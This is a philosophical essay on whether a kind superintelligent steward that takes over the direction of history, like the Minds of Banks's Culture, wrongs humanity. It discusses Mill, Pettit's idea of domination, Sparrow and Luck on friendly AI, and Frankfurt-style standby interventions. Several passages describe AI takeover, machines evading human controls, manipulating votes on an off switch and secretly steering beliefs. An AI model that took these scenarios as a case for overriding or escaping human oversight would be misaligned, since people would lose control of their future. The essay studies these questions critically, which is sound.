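A steward that took over the direction of history would end humanity's influence on it, yet it may seem to take nothing from most individuals, who have never had any noticeable effect on history. Suppose that total human influence is one and that all 8.2 billion people have equal shares. When the steward takes over, the total falls from one to zero, but each person loses only 1 ÷ 8,200,000,000, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Real shares are very unequal, but even someone with a million times the average has only about one part in 8,200.

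Adding up each person's loss of influence does little to strengthen the destiny objection. If the value of influence is proportional to its size, all 8.2 billion people together lose only as much as one absolute ruler would lose by abdicating. Few people would consider a deposed king's loss of power a great harm, so if humanity lost nothing else, the objection would hardly be worth making.

The objection must therefore concern something that people have collectively, or each person's membership in the collective that has it. But humanity's total share of control over history can't be all that matters. If a human emperor took control of the world, that total would be unchanged and human choices would still explain the course of history, but his share would be one and everyone else's would be zero. People's ability to take part matters, as well as having a human in charge.

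This also answers the complaint that most people are already passengers, with no control over where history goes. Few people in a reasonably free country will ever lead it, but they can argue about policy, vote out the government and sometimes hold office themselves. A serf in 1300 could do none of this, and billions of people today can do very little of it. Their exclusion is an injustice, but excluding everyone else would not correct it.

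### Taking part

Taking part in a shared achievement can be worth far more to a person than their share of influence over the result. When a choir of a hundred sings Verdi's Requiem, a tenor in the back row contributes perhaps a hundredth of the sound, and the audience might not notice if he stayed at home. But his satisfaction isn't that small, because he sang the Requiem, as did everyone else in the choir. If the conductor secretly played a recording while the singers mouthed the words, the audience might hear a better performance, but none of the singers would have sung the Requiem, and they would all lose that satisfaction.

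Lederman fears that he would understand too little of a superintelligence's projects to feel part of them, which would mean losing this kind of good.

Understanding a project is different from having a part in it. Most people can't follow modern physics, yet many still say that "we" discovered the Higgs boson. Conversely, someone might perfectly understand how a Mind was building a bridge and have no part in the work. Stilz points out that she greatly values her university even though she can't name all its deans and doesn't go to college-wide faculty meetings. She does her job willingly, and she would be upset if the university merged with another, even if her terms of employment stayed the same.

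Understanding still matters, because it allows people to take part later. A child who can't follow physics today may become a physicist, and teachers and popular writers can explain some of it in the meantime. Hofstadter fears a gap as wide as the one between cockroaches and us, which no schooling would close. People couldn't contribute to the Minds' projects, judge whether they were going well, or even say what they were for.

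Lederman thinks philosophers would still need to weigh arguments and make up their own minds even if machines had found all the arguments. People could remain involved in politics in the same way, since parliaments regularly debate and amend bills that civil servants have drafted. This would work as long as people could tell a good proposal from a bad one. If they approved whatever the Minds suggested because they couldn't check it, their votes would explain little of what happened.

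People and machines might first have a useful partnership. Another reader of Lederman's essay quotes J. C. R. Licklider, a pioneer of interactive computing, who conceded in 1960 that machines would do most of the thinking in the distant future. He expected people and computers to work closely together before then, perhaps for 10 years and perhaps for 500, and thought this would be the most creative and exciting period in intellectual history. People could keep their part in the work during such a partnership, even though machines did much of it better. Licklider didn't say what people should do after it ended.

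The value of membership also depends on the person. Stilz quotes a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, who compared his allegiance to a government to his relationship with a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude wouldn't feel robbed if a steward took over. It would be odd to insist that he had suffered a great loss, though he would lose the chance to change his mind.

### Mill and the good despot

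The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, attacks the old saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were guaranteed to be good. For the sake of argument, he grants the monarch good laws, fair courts, light taxes and able officials. He notes that a king would have to be all-seeing to achieve this, and has no more hours in his day than a labourer, but he sets that difficulty aside too. This leaves one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing everything for a passive people. Mill's description, written almost a century and a half before Yudkowsky's essay, comes very close to a passenger future.

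Most of Mill's case against a good despot concerns the effect on people's characters. He argues that few people will think hard about public affairs if their thoughts can have no effect, so they understand politics only as well as someone who has never handled a tool understands a craft. They also stop caring about their country when they have nothing to do for it. Mill even thinks that, in a civilised country, a good despot is worse than a bad one, because a bad despot may leave people alone once he has his pleasures, while a good one insists on making them conduct their own business better. His example is Colbert, the minister of Louis XIV, who made French manufacturers follow fixed processes. He also blames the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans too feeble to resist Tiberius.

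Taking part in public affairs has the opposite effect. Mill observes that most people's work is a routine that never takes their thoughts beyond themselves and their families. A shopkeeper who serves on a jury has to weigh interests that aren't his own, and he learns to feel that he is "one of the public". Mill thought that this kind of service had educated ordinary Athenians to a level no other people had reached.

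Mill may well be right about juries, but he offers little evidence for his larger claims about national character, and some of it consists of crude stereotypes about "Orientals" and southern Europeans. Even if those claims were all true, they wouldn't support the destiny objection, because people who grow dull, selfish and listless under a steward are living worse lives, and the objection is supposed to apply even when every life goes well. A wise steward could also prevent much of the damage by leaving towns, schools and courts to the people who use them. These responsibilities would have to be real, since Mill thinks people exert themselves only when their thinking has some practical use.

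Mill devotes only a few lines to self-rule as such. He writes that people under a despot are "without any potential voice in their own destiny" and that a will other than their own decides everything for them, which is the loss of authorship. But he immediately asks what sort of human beings such a government can produce, as if the lack of a voice mattered mainly because of its effects. He therefore supports Yudkowsky less than he first seems to.

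Mill also considers a despot who keeps supreme power but lets people speak freely, run local affairs and elect councils. He agrees that this would remove many of the evils of despotism. But sooner or later most people would oppose something the despot wanted. He would then have to give way and become a constitutional king, suppress them, or face a conflict he was bound to lose. A Mind wouldn't lose that conflict, so only Mill's other complaint would apply, that people could never forget they were free only because their ruler allowed it. That complaint is about domination rather than authorship, since a people in this position might still be making most of its own history.

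Mill makes an exception for a temporary dictator who, like Solon in Athens, uses all his power to remove whatever prevents the people from being free. He also spent most of his career at the East India Company, and in *On Liberty* he defended despotism over peoples he considered barbarous, provided that it improved them. A Mind could defend ruling us in the same way, and it would have much better grounds for thinking itself superior than the Company's officials had.

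### Nations under kind rulers

Colonial officials often said they ruled for the good of the governed, and some tried to. After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a commission that was supposed to ensure this in certain territories by demanding annual reports and publicising abuses. Stilz uses this history to argue against the view that colonies deserved independence only because their rulers treated them unjustly. That view easily explains what was wrong with King Leopold's Congo, where up to half the inhabitants died. But it implies that people in a colony whose rulers respected their basic rights would have had nothing to complain about. Stilz thinks most of us would disagree, because citizens want to be "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits.

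A vote doesn't always satisfy people either. Stilz imagines that France had annexed Libya in 2011 after overthrowing Muammar Gaddafi, governed it justly and made every Libyan a full French citizen. She believes the Libyans would still have had a claim to a country of their own. The case resembles the Culture, where machines have votes too. If Minds and humans voted together and the Minds far outnumbered the humans, every human would have an equal vote, but humans would never decide anything the Minds opposed.

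Stilz explains the wrong by saying that a state depends on its citizens' cooperation, which lets them see it as something they have made together. She accepts that people can come to feel this way even about a state that began with a conquest. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, yet Hawaiians later voted overwhelmingly for statehood. The people of the Culture might be just as content with the Minds. But if the Minds can run an Orbital without anyone's taxes, votes or obedience, their government doesn't depend on human cooperation, so people can approve of it wholeheartedly without having made it.

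Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, place less value on self-rule. They start from what they call encompassing groups, such as nations and some religious communities, whose cultures shape their members' tastes, careers and friendships. Membership is an important part of people's identity, and it depends on belonging and being recognised, not on achievement. Because people's well-being is tied to these groups, it matters that the groups prosper and that others respect them. Self-government is valuable when it helps achieve this, and Margalit and Raz deny that it has any value of its own.

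Humanity is an odd candidate for such a group. Belonging to it requires no achievement, but people share little culture across the whole species and don't usually identify one another as human. The arrival of Minds might change that, because being human would then distinguish people from others around them, as being Welsh does in London. People might also feel more strongly that they belonged together.

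Margalit and Raz examine an argument that self-government is valuable in itself. According to this argument, membership of a group is an important part of a person's life, so people need to express it in public. Politics is an essential part of public life, so the group needs its own government. Margalit and Raz accept most of this but reject the conclusion. People can express their membership through the arts or in clubs, and those who want politics can pursue it in a state that several nations share. They add that politics is optional in normal times, and that people who ignore it aren't leading stunted lives.

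They also deny that a group's interests have moral weight apart from their value to individuals. An American moon landing may raise the world's opinion of the United States without benefiting any Americans. If they are right, a loss to humanity wouldn't matter unless it was also a loss to some human being. This is another reason to understand the destiny objection in terms of membership.

Taken on its own, Margalit and Raz's case for self-government seems to favour a benevolent steward, who could protect human cultures better than human governments have. But when they argue against separate nation states, they assume that people can take part in politics somewhere. David Lloyd George, who grew up speaking Welsh, didn't need a Welsh state to become prime minister, because he could lead the British one. A passenger future has no such office. Margalit and Raz insist that the option of politics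 must remain open, and say that people miss valuable opportunities if it doesn't.

They would disagree with Stilz about the Libyans, but both papers support the idea that people should have a real part in some political community. Neither paper shows that the other members must all be human. If Minds and people could govern together on terms that gave human choices real weight, humanity would be a co-author of its history, and MacIntyre thinks people are never more than co-authors of their own lives.

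### Destiny without a goal

The word "destiny" can suggest that history has an intended destination. In *Amputation of Destiny*, the imaginary transhumanists use it in this sense when they tell Yudkowsky that he will never stop intelligent life from achieving its destiny. An objection to stewards can't rest on that idea, because if humanity's destiny were to settle the galaxy, the Minds would get it there sooner. It would also be unclear who, other than people themselves, had set that goal.

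When he speaks for himself, he says that people need a destiny to *make*, which implies that nobody has settled it yet. The same is true of an individual life, since Velleman's politician can live out a good story without anyone deciding beforehand how it should end. The word "amputation" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that humanity already has a long future to cut off, when without a steward it might have had a short one.

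When a steward takes over, human choices no longer explain the course of history, and people can no longer join with others in making it. This is a loss even if the steward chooses better than people would have. A human emperor would inflict much the same loss on everyone else. The objection doesn't depend on humanity ever having been a single agent, or on history heading anywhere in particular.

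The objection also does not depend on the steward choosing something people would have rejected. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she wants the department to decide. She would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if he appointed her preferred candidate.

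## Whether a kind superior still dominates

Stilz's complaint about the dean is partly about who has the final say. If her department can choose its staff only when the dean agrees, it isn't really in charge of hiring. Mill made a similar complaint about the good despot, whose subjects could never forget that they were free only because he allowed it. Republican political theory, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, makes this idea part of its definition of freedom, holding that people are free only if nobody has a master's power over them. On this view, a steward would make people unfree just by being able to overrule them at will, however well it treated them.

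Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republican freedom. In an interview, *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), he says the Romans already recognised that a slave whose master seldom interfered was still unfree. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, explains how Pettit uses this "lucky slave" against the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. That view implies that a slave is free if her kindly owner leaves her alone. Pettit finds this absurd, since slavery is the clearest example of unfreedom, and he concludes that freedom requires more than being left alone.

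### What counts as domination

Pettit's 1996 definition, which *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere;
2. it can do so with impunity and at will;
3. the interference would affect certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

In 1997 Pettit worded the second condition as interference "on an arbitrary basis", but by 2012 he had changed it to interference that the person affected does not control. The new wording makes it easier to see why a government need not be a master. A tax inspector takes far more money from most people than a blackmailer would, but a taxpayer can appeal against the bill and vote for lower taxes, while a blackmailer's victim can only hope that the blackmailer stays reasonable. Pettit thinks power is compatible with freedom when the people under it can contest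 it effectively. They must be able to challenge a decision that ignores their interests as they see them, and have a real chance of stopping it. He calls this ability to exert power in return "antipower".

Domination doesn't require the powerful party to do anything. *Faculty Book*, a Princeton Alumni Weekly article on one of Pettit's books, gives his example of the American colonies. The British crown did not always interfere with them, but Pettit thinks its power to do so was reason enough for revolt.

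Some critics reply that nobody is ever free on this definition, because a person's neighbours could always band together and attack her. Pettit can answer that an unorganised crowd isn't an agent and so can't be anyone's master. Whether or not that answer works for crowds, it doesn't exempt a steward, which is plainly an agent with plans of its own.

The Culture's Minds easily meet all three conditions. In Banks's *Excession* (1996), the Mind of a ship called the *Grey Area* reads people's memories without their permission. Other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname, which may hurt it badly, but the people whose memories it reads can do nothing to it. Minds that restrain one another make abuse less likely, but people still have no control over them, just as peasants whom a strong king protected from their local lord had no control over the king.

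When a human institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it, for instance by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that reform can't fix domination that comes from a gap in ability rather than from the design of an institution. An independent central bank is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. Legislators could give themselves the same legal power over a superintelligence, but it would do little if they couldn't follow what the machine was doing or make it obey.

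Pettit also offers a quick test of freedom, the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear of intimidation or rebuke. Someone who fails it has good reason to watch her words around an employer, creditor or official whose goodwill she needs.

The people of the Culture would seem to pass the eyeball test. The composer Ziller argues with the Mind that runs his Orbital, and he neither flatters it nor appears to fear it. But people can feel at ease and still be dominated. *Freedom*, an article on Pettit's theory from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a prisoner who learns to want only what the warden permits. The prisoner is no longer frustrated, but he has not set himself free. A citizen who has never wanted anything a Mind would refuse may be in the same position. The eyeball test works well between people because they usually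 sense when they depend on someone's mood, but it is less reliable with a Mind whose mood never changes.

### Pets of a friendly machine

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine that if people were lucky, computers might decide to "keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, liked the idea, and said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow finds it appalling, and in his 2023 paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* he uses Pettit's theory to explain why.

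Sparrow's target is the hope that researchers can make superintelligence safe by making it care about people. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates the argument in steps before disputing it. In a slightly shorter form, it runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. They are not free if anything dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
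4. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The fourth step needs the most support, because a friendly machine would presumably interfere only for people's good. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. Pettit says much the same about paternalism. If I act on my view of your interests and dismiss your view as inferior, my will is in charge rather than yours, even if my view is better.

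A friendlier machine might ask people what they want, listen to their debates and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service is supposed to do. Sparrow grants that this idea has some merit, but he thinks a government must both listen to its citizens' reasons and be at their mercy if they find its own reasons unconvincing. The final check on any government, in his view, is that its citizens can overthrow it. People who write about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, which is why they want it to be friendly. If they are right, it would listen to people only as long as it wanted to.

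Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows that people may sometimes ought to agree to become a machine's pets, but says they should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. Luck uses air travel to explain why the quality of the best outcome matters. Most of us board planes despite a small chance of a crash because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could expect were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, we would stay home whatever the odds. Luck notes that this assumes staying home isn't worse, and that a person fleeing a war might take the plane anyway.

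Sparrow's argument also leaves out what a steward could do about the masters people already have. Workers depend on employers, tenants on landlords, and many women on violent husbands. Pettit thinks freedom requires a safety net, because people without one are at others' mercy. The Culture provides such a safety net, has no employers or landlords, and uses slap-drones to deal with violent people. A woman who escaped a brutal household by moving to an Orbital would still have a master, but she would never notice it. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so a republican has to compare many minor masters with a single overwhelmingly powerful one, and it isn't obvious that the single one is worse. This comparison doesn't support the case for a steward against Yudkowsky, however, because nobody in his equally rich future without Minds would need to depend on employers or landlords either.

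### A machine that could never want to do harm

The hardest case for Sparrow is a superintelligence that is certain never to turn on people because it will never want to. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He replies that the machine could still destroy us if it wanted to, so we would still live only with its permission. We would remain free only if the machine *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to.

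He doubts that this solves the problem. A machine that can't form certain desires may not be a genuine agent, and so may not be genuinely intelligent. It may also be impossible for anyone to impose such limits on a superintelligence. And if its makers did permanently fix its idea of our interests, any mistake in that idea would be permanent too.

Luck rejects the first of these doubts because most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents. He is surely right, but his example also casts doubt on the distinction Sparrow needs. Suppose one slave owner will never want to beat anyone, and another is so squeamish that he can't want to. It would be strange if only the second man's slaves were free. Neither group has any control over its owner, and Pettit's later wording makes control by the people affected the test of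 freedom. For the machine, that test depends on who maintains the limits on its desires. If people had written the limits and could revise them, the limits would resemble a constitution. But if people could no longer revise them, later generations would live under rules that nobody could contest, even if the rules were excellent.

People who define freedom as the absence of interference can instead say that the lucky slave is unfree because her luck may run out. Her owner may die, go bankrupt or lose his temper, and she has to plan for this. If there were no such risk, they would see no loss of freedom to explain.

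Much of the lucky slave example's force does come from such risks, since no real slave could count on her owner. But the example seems to keep some force without them. Imagine a woman of forty whose father keeps her passport and bank card. He is devoted to her, hands them over whenever she asks, and will never refuse. She has everything she could get by holding them herself, yet most people in her position would want them back, and would think less of him if he said there was no need. She lacks the standing of an adult who doesn't have to ask. A Mind can't restore that standing as easily as the father can, because its power lies in its own abilities, which it can't hand over.

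This remaining loss is real but probably modest. A superintelligence would also meet Pettit's conditions for domination very easily. Even a Mind that only did mathematics at the bottom of the ocean would dominate everyone on Earth if it could interfere with them, though few people would call them its slaves. People who had to trust such a Mind without knowing its character would have far more reason to object, but they would be objecting to the danger, and the destiny objection is supposed to apply to stewards known to be kind.

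Domination, unlike importance, does explain why Yudkowsky objects only to greater minds that are nearby. Whether a mind can dominate us depends on whether it is close enough to interfere with us, not on whether it composes better music than we do.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck's main reply is that Sparrow's argument proves too much, because anyone it convinces should also want God not to exist. God, as many philosophers of religion conceive of him, is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as any friendly machine. He could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. His goodness makes no difference, since Sparrow has already said that kindness isn't enough. It also wouldn't help if God never intervened in the world, because he still could.

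Luck addresses this to people who would like God to exist, including those who don't believe he does. Others will accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God and doesn't want the universe to be like that. Yudkowsky, who made much the same comparison when he complained about Aslan, would accept the conclusion too.

The comparison is more awkward for believers. A Christian may reply that God is good by nature and could not have been otherwise, whereas a machine's goodness depends on the skill of its engineers. She may also reply that a creator has a claim on his creatures, but people would create a superintelligence, so any such claim would be people's claim on it. At most, these replies show that some beings may have a right to dominate people in Pettit's sense, which is close to what Luck believes. They don't show that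 God doesn't dominate people.

Luck also quotes a passage in which Pettit wonders whether his ideal republic is beyond human beings, and whether perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain it. Luck thinks this may show that Pettit's instincts differ from Sparrow's. He concedes that it may be only a figure of speech, and it probably is. Pettit seems to be asking whether citizens and officials could be incorruptible enough to run a free state, which is different from wanting an incorruptible ruler over them.

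### Two futures and the best amount of freedom

Luck then disputes the first step, that people should want to be free, by describing two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, and the technology makes them decadent and fearful despite the machine's efforts. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or may soon build one. In the first, the machine can't act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

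The second future is clearly better, although its machine dominates people and the first future's machine doesn't. Luck infers that we should want what he calls optimal freedom, rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom is as much as we can have while something remains able to overrule us for the right reasons. In his view, it should step in to stop only some wrongs. It would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly, because the parent's freedom also matters.

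Luck's example is persuasive about genocide but less so about stewards in general, because the aliens are innocent third parties. Even committed republicans want somebody to stop murderers, and they want courts and voters to control whoever does it. Luck rules out that control by making all of humanity guilty, so that only an outsider can help. A steward that governs a passenger future would go much further, deciding how people organise their society and what they attempt, even when no one else is at risk. The example might justify a machine that only prevented attacks on other civilisations, but such a machine would have a much narrower role than a Mind running the Culture.

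Luck and Sparrow disagree less than they seem to about whether people lose something. Luck accepts that the machine reduces people's freedom and says only that he hopes he wouldn't begrudge it. That reduction is enough for the destiny objection. Luck goes further when he claims that if a friendly superintelligence turned out to be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the right kind of agent caused it. His two futures don't establish that, because people can still lose something when the agent who takes it is right to do so.

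In a short reply in the same journal, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) contend that Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. The second claim is easy to defend, because Luck's case depends on having the right kind of agent in charge, and people who don't understand a machine can hardly tell whether it is that kind. The first claim is less obvious. One reason to accept it is that if people understand a machine, some of them can probably adjust it, and those few would then have power over everyone else. The machine would also be much less like God, whom nobody adjusts. Luck himself wasn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He does not seem to have published an answer to the reply.

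### Parents and mothers

Luck finds support for optimal freedom in family life. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children. A society could prevent this only by watching families so closely that children lost the intimacy and care they need. She recommends raising children in the least dominating way that still provides intimacy and care. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and doesn't claim that adults are as vulnerable as children.

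Good parents have power over their children, but they are also preparing to give it up. A mother who still chose her son's meals and friends when he was thirty would have failed at part of the job, however wise her choices. Parents also answer to other adults, since a neighbour can report them and a court can remove the child.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail because it would be much cleverer than people and would find ways round their controls. He said a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He argued that a machine with maternal instincts would not want to get rid of them, because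 it would not want the people it cared for to die. He admitted that he did not know how to build one.

Hinton agrees with Sparrow about the balance of power but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects people to lose control whatever they do, so he regards a caring superior as the only good outcome left. Sparrow would say that we can still choose not to build one.

Some of Hinton's colleagues disliked his comparison of AI to a mother. Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher who spoke at the same conference, called it the wrong framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, preferred to aim for collaboration between people and machines. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic, but he wanted machines to have a built-in drive to obey people as well as empathy for them. If machines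 could be made to stay obedient, people would remain in charge, and the comparison would no longer fit.

Hinton's comparison also stretches the word "control". A crying baby has the power to get its mother out of bed, but no say in whether the family moves to Canada. It can't contest a decision, or even know that anyone has made one. By Pettit's standard the mother controls the baby, even though she uses her power lovingly. If Hinton is right about the alternatives, a similar arrangement may well be the best humanity can hope for. But humans still wouldn't decide their own future, and unlike the baby, they might never outgrow their dependence.

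### Domination without lost authorship, and the reverse

A steward that has absolute power and makes all the decisions dominates people and also takes away their authorship of history. Either loss can occur without the other, though they usually occur together and are easy to treat as one.

| | People's choices explain their history | A steward's choices explain their history |
|---|---|---|
| A steward could overrule people at will | A colony that its distant rulers leave alone | A passenger future under Minds that nobody can remove |
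| Nobody could overrule people at will | Self-government with no superior minds | A steward that people can switch off but never do |

The American colonies were close to the top left case for long periods. Their assemblies passed laws and raised taxes while London mostly paid attention to other things. The free colonists made much of their own history, though the crown could have stopped them. A superintelligence that watched over people but held back would leave them in a similar position.

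The essay *The Solved World* denies that people living under a benevolent superintelligence really have any agency. It argues that if a machine handled medicine and logistics but deliberately left politics, relationships and art to humans, these would be mere "enclosures", because the machine would have decided where the fences went. This is a good point about domination, but people can be dominated and still have agency. A tenant farmer whose landlord could evict him tomorrow lacks security and has every reason to want it, but he has still ploughed the field and chosen what to sow, and he deserves credit for a good harvest.

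In the bottom right case, suppose the steward has an off switch that any majority of voters can use. The switch ends domination only if people understand what the steward is doing well enough to judge it, can manage without the steward, and aren't talked out of voting against it by the steward itself. If turning off the Hub would kill everyone on the Orbital, the switch gives them little control, because they can't use it without dying.

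Suppose all these conditions hold, and every year people vote by a large majority to leave the steward on, then pay no further attention. The steward makes peace with one neighbour, goes to war with another, and decides which planets to settle. Nobody dominates these people, because they could dismiss the steward whenever they liked. They also have a little authorship, since their vote explains why the steward is still in office. But their vote doesn't explain the war or the choice of planets, so they hardly direct what their society does.

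Pettit's theory gives no grounds for objecting to these people's situation, and it isn't meant to. He defines freedom as independence from masters, and values taking part in government chiefly because it helps keep masters away. The remedies therefore differ. A reliable switch would answer Sparrow's objection, but people who wanted to shape their own history would have to make some of the decisions themselves, including some that the steward would have made better.

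## Stewards who hold back, and people who choose them

A kind steward could leave the big decisions to people and intervene only when something was about to go badly wrong. This standby steward would still dominate people in Pettit's sense, since they couldn't stop it from changing its conditions for intervening. Whether it would also end their authorship depends on whether unused power can affect who made a decision.

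### Black and Jones

Almost all philosophers used to agree that a person is morally responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacks this principle with a story. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, but prefers not to reveal himself. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to choose something else, Black will threaten, drug or hypnotise him, or interfere directly with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he deserves the same praise or blame as if Black had never existed.

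Frankfurt's reason is that Black plays no part in explaining what Jones did, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without him. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place, so his story is easy to adapt to an AI steward. Suppose two countries nearly go to war over a river, and a standby steward would have disabled their weapons before the first shot. Their governments negotiate for three years and sign a treaty dividing the water. The steward made war impossible, but the diplomats made peace just as they would have without it.

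The argument may work even better for authorship than for responsibility, because authorship depends on what explains history, and Frankfurt's case rests on explanation. John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control.

Some critics reply that Jones still has a small alternative, since he could have shown a sign, such as a twitch, that would have prompted Black to act. The course text *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* reports Frankfurt's answer that a mere sign comes before any decision and has no moral significance of its own. Alvarez's *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’* makes the deeper objection that, given what we mean by acting, nothing could cause a person to perform an action he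 can't avoid. If so, Black might move Jones's arm but could never make him act. A steward doesn't face this problem, because it can disable the missiles without making anybody do anything.

### Rescues and hidden guidance

A steward that never intervened would leave people to make all of their own history, but also to suffer its plagues. *Amputation of Destiny* complains that Aslan is superfluous, but it also calls his hundred-year absence from Narnia "kind of an awful thing to do". A kind steward will want to rescue people at least a few times, and even a few rescues can change who deserves credit for the whole history.

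Suppose humanity faces a hundred crises in turn, each with a 3 per cent chance of destroying it. The steward steps in only when people are about to fail, which happens about three times. People handle the other 97 crises themselves and deserve full credit for each. But without help, they had only a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving all hundred, or just under 5 per cent. Civilisation therefore still exists in large part because of the steward, even though it stayed out of nearly every decision.

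Rescues can also steer history. A steward that prevented coups only against governments it approved of could influence who governs without ever writing a law or appointing a minister. After two centuries, most surviving governments would probably be ones it liked. The condition for intervening therefore matters as much as how often the steward intervenes. People would still have a vast range of possible histories if a steward stopped only the release of engineered plagues, but very few if it stopped every bad choice.

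Black could also get his way without using force. If he made sure Jones read the right newspaper article a week earlier, Jones would seem to decide by himself, but he might have decided differently without Black. So Frankfurt's reasoning doesn't show that people's choices are still their own when someone secretly guides them. Likewise, a steward that stays on standby only because it has already arranged what everyone believes isn't really holding back.

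### Guaranteed outcomes

In Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize*, a powerful AI aims to ensure that you have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you the other $250 and leaves. On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. On another, you never really controlled the outcome, because if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you a million dollars whatever you do.

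| | You earn nothing | You earn $500,000 | You earn $999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $500,000 | $999,750 |
| An AI tops you up to a million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| An AI gives you a million regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |

On the second view, the unconditional gift interferes less than the $250, even though it is 4,000 times as large, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. With the top-up, nothing you earn makes any difference until you pass a million.

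Frankfurt's reasoning supports the first view. If you had earned exactly a million and the AI had given you nothing, the money would have been entirely your own work. But the second view also identifies a real loss, because a safety net that nobody uses can remove much of what was at stake, even if it leaves authorship intact. A woman who works for forty years to keep her family out of poverty may learn that a rich uncle would never have let them go hungry. She still fed her children, but their future didn't depend on her work in the way she thought.

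A steward that guarantees outcomes also limits what people can do. A novelist whose publisher accepts only happy endings may write every word of her books, but she can't write a tragedy. If the steward rules out only famine and nuclear war, few people will mind, and they will still have many possible futures to choose from. The loss grows as the steward guarantees more, until people can decide only how to reach results it has already chosen.

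People who know about the safety net may also behave differently. Frankfurt imagines a man named Jones who decides to do something, is then threatened to make him do it, and is so frightened that he forgets his own decision. He acts because of the threat. In another version, Jones would have given in to the threat but acts entirely on his earlier decision, so the threat doesn't explain his action. Governments that know about a steward might resemble either man. A general who knows that the steward will stop every missile can safely threaten his neighbours more often. If he does, the steward influences history without intervening.

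Secrecy would avoid this problem. Yudkowsky considers a helper that pretends it won't come to the rescue and then does. He remarks that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two heads of the American central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but he rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

He himself suggests a world with better rules, where nobody adjusts the results. He notes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes. They know there are no exceptions, so they learn how gravity works and build accordingly. Courts similarly follow precedent because people can plan around a predictable law, even if a fresh judgment would sometimes be wiser. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such rules, fades into the background and disappears once nobody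 needs it.

One reader doubted that the rules could be simple enough. Unlike gravity, a rule against starvation requires recognising a person, so something intelligent would have to apply it. Yudkowsky answered that judges also think in complicated ways, but people can predict them because people think in similar ways. He conceded that a world with meddling gods cleverer than humans would be less predictable.

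Even predictable rules don't guarantee authorship, because the steward could choose them with a particular history in mind. Nations also live with mountains and rivers they didn't choose, but nobody arranged those to bring about a particular outcome. If a steward could foresee three centuries of events under each possible set of rules and picked the rules that led to the history it liked best, it could vanish on the first day and still have settled nearly everything. Yudkowsky accepts this sort of consequence, admitting that his preference depends on how the helper reaches its decisions as well as on what it does.

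### A machine that is nobody

The non-sentient superintelligence that Yudkowsky wants couldn't replace humans as the main characters of history, but it could still be by far the most influential agent. Villagers who have to move every spring because a river floods their valley aren't deciding where to live, even though the river isn't a person. Likewise, if a non-sentient machine chose every war and treaty, human choices would explain nothing about the course of history, even though no other person's choices had replaced them.

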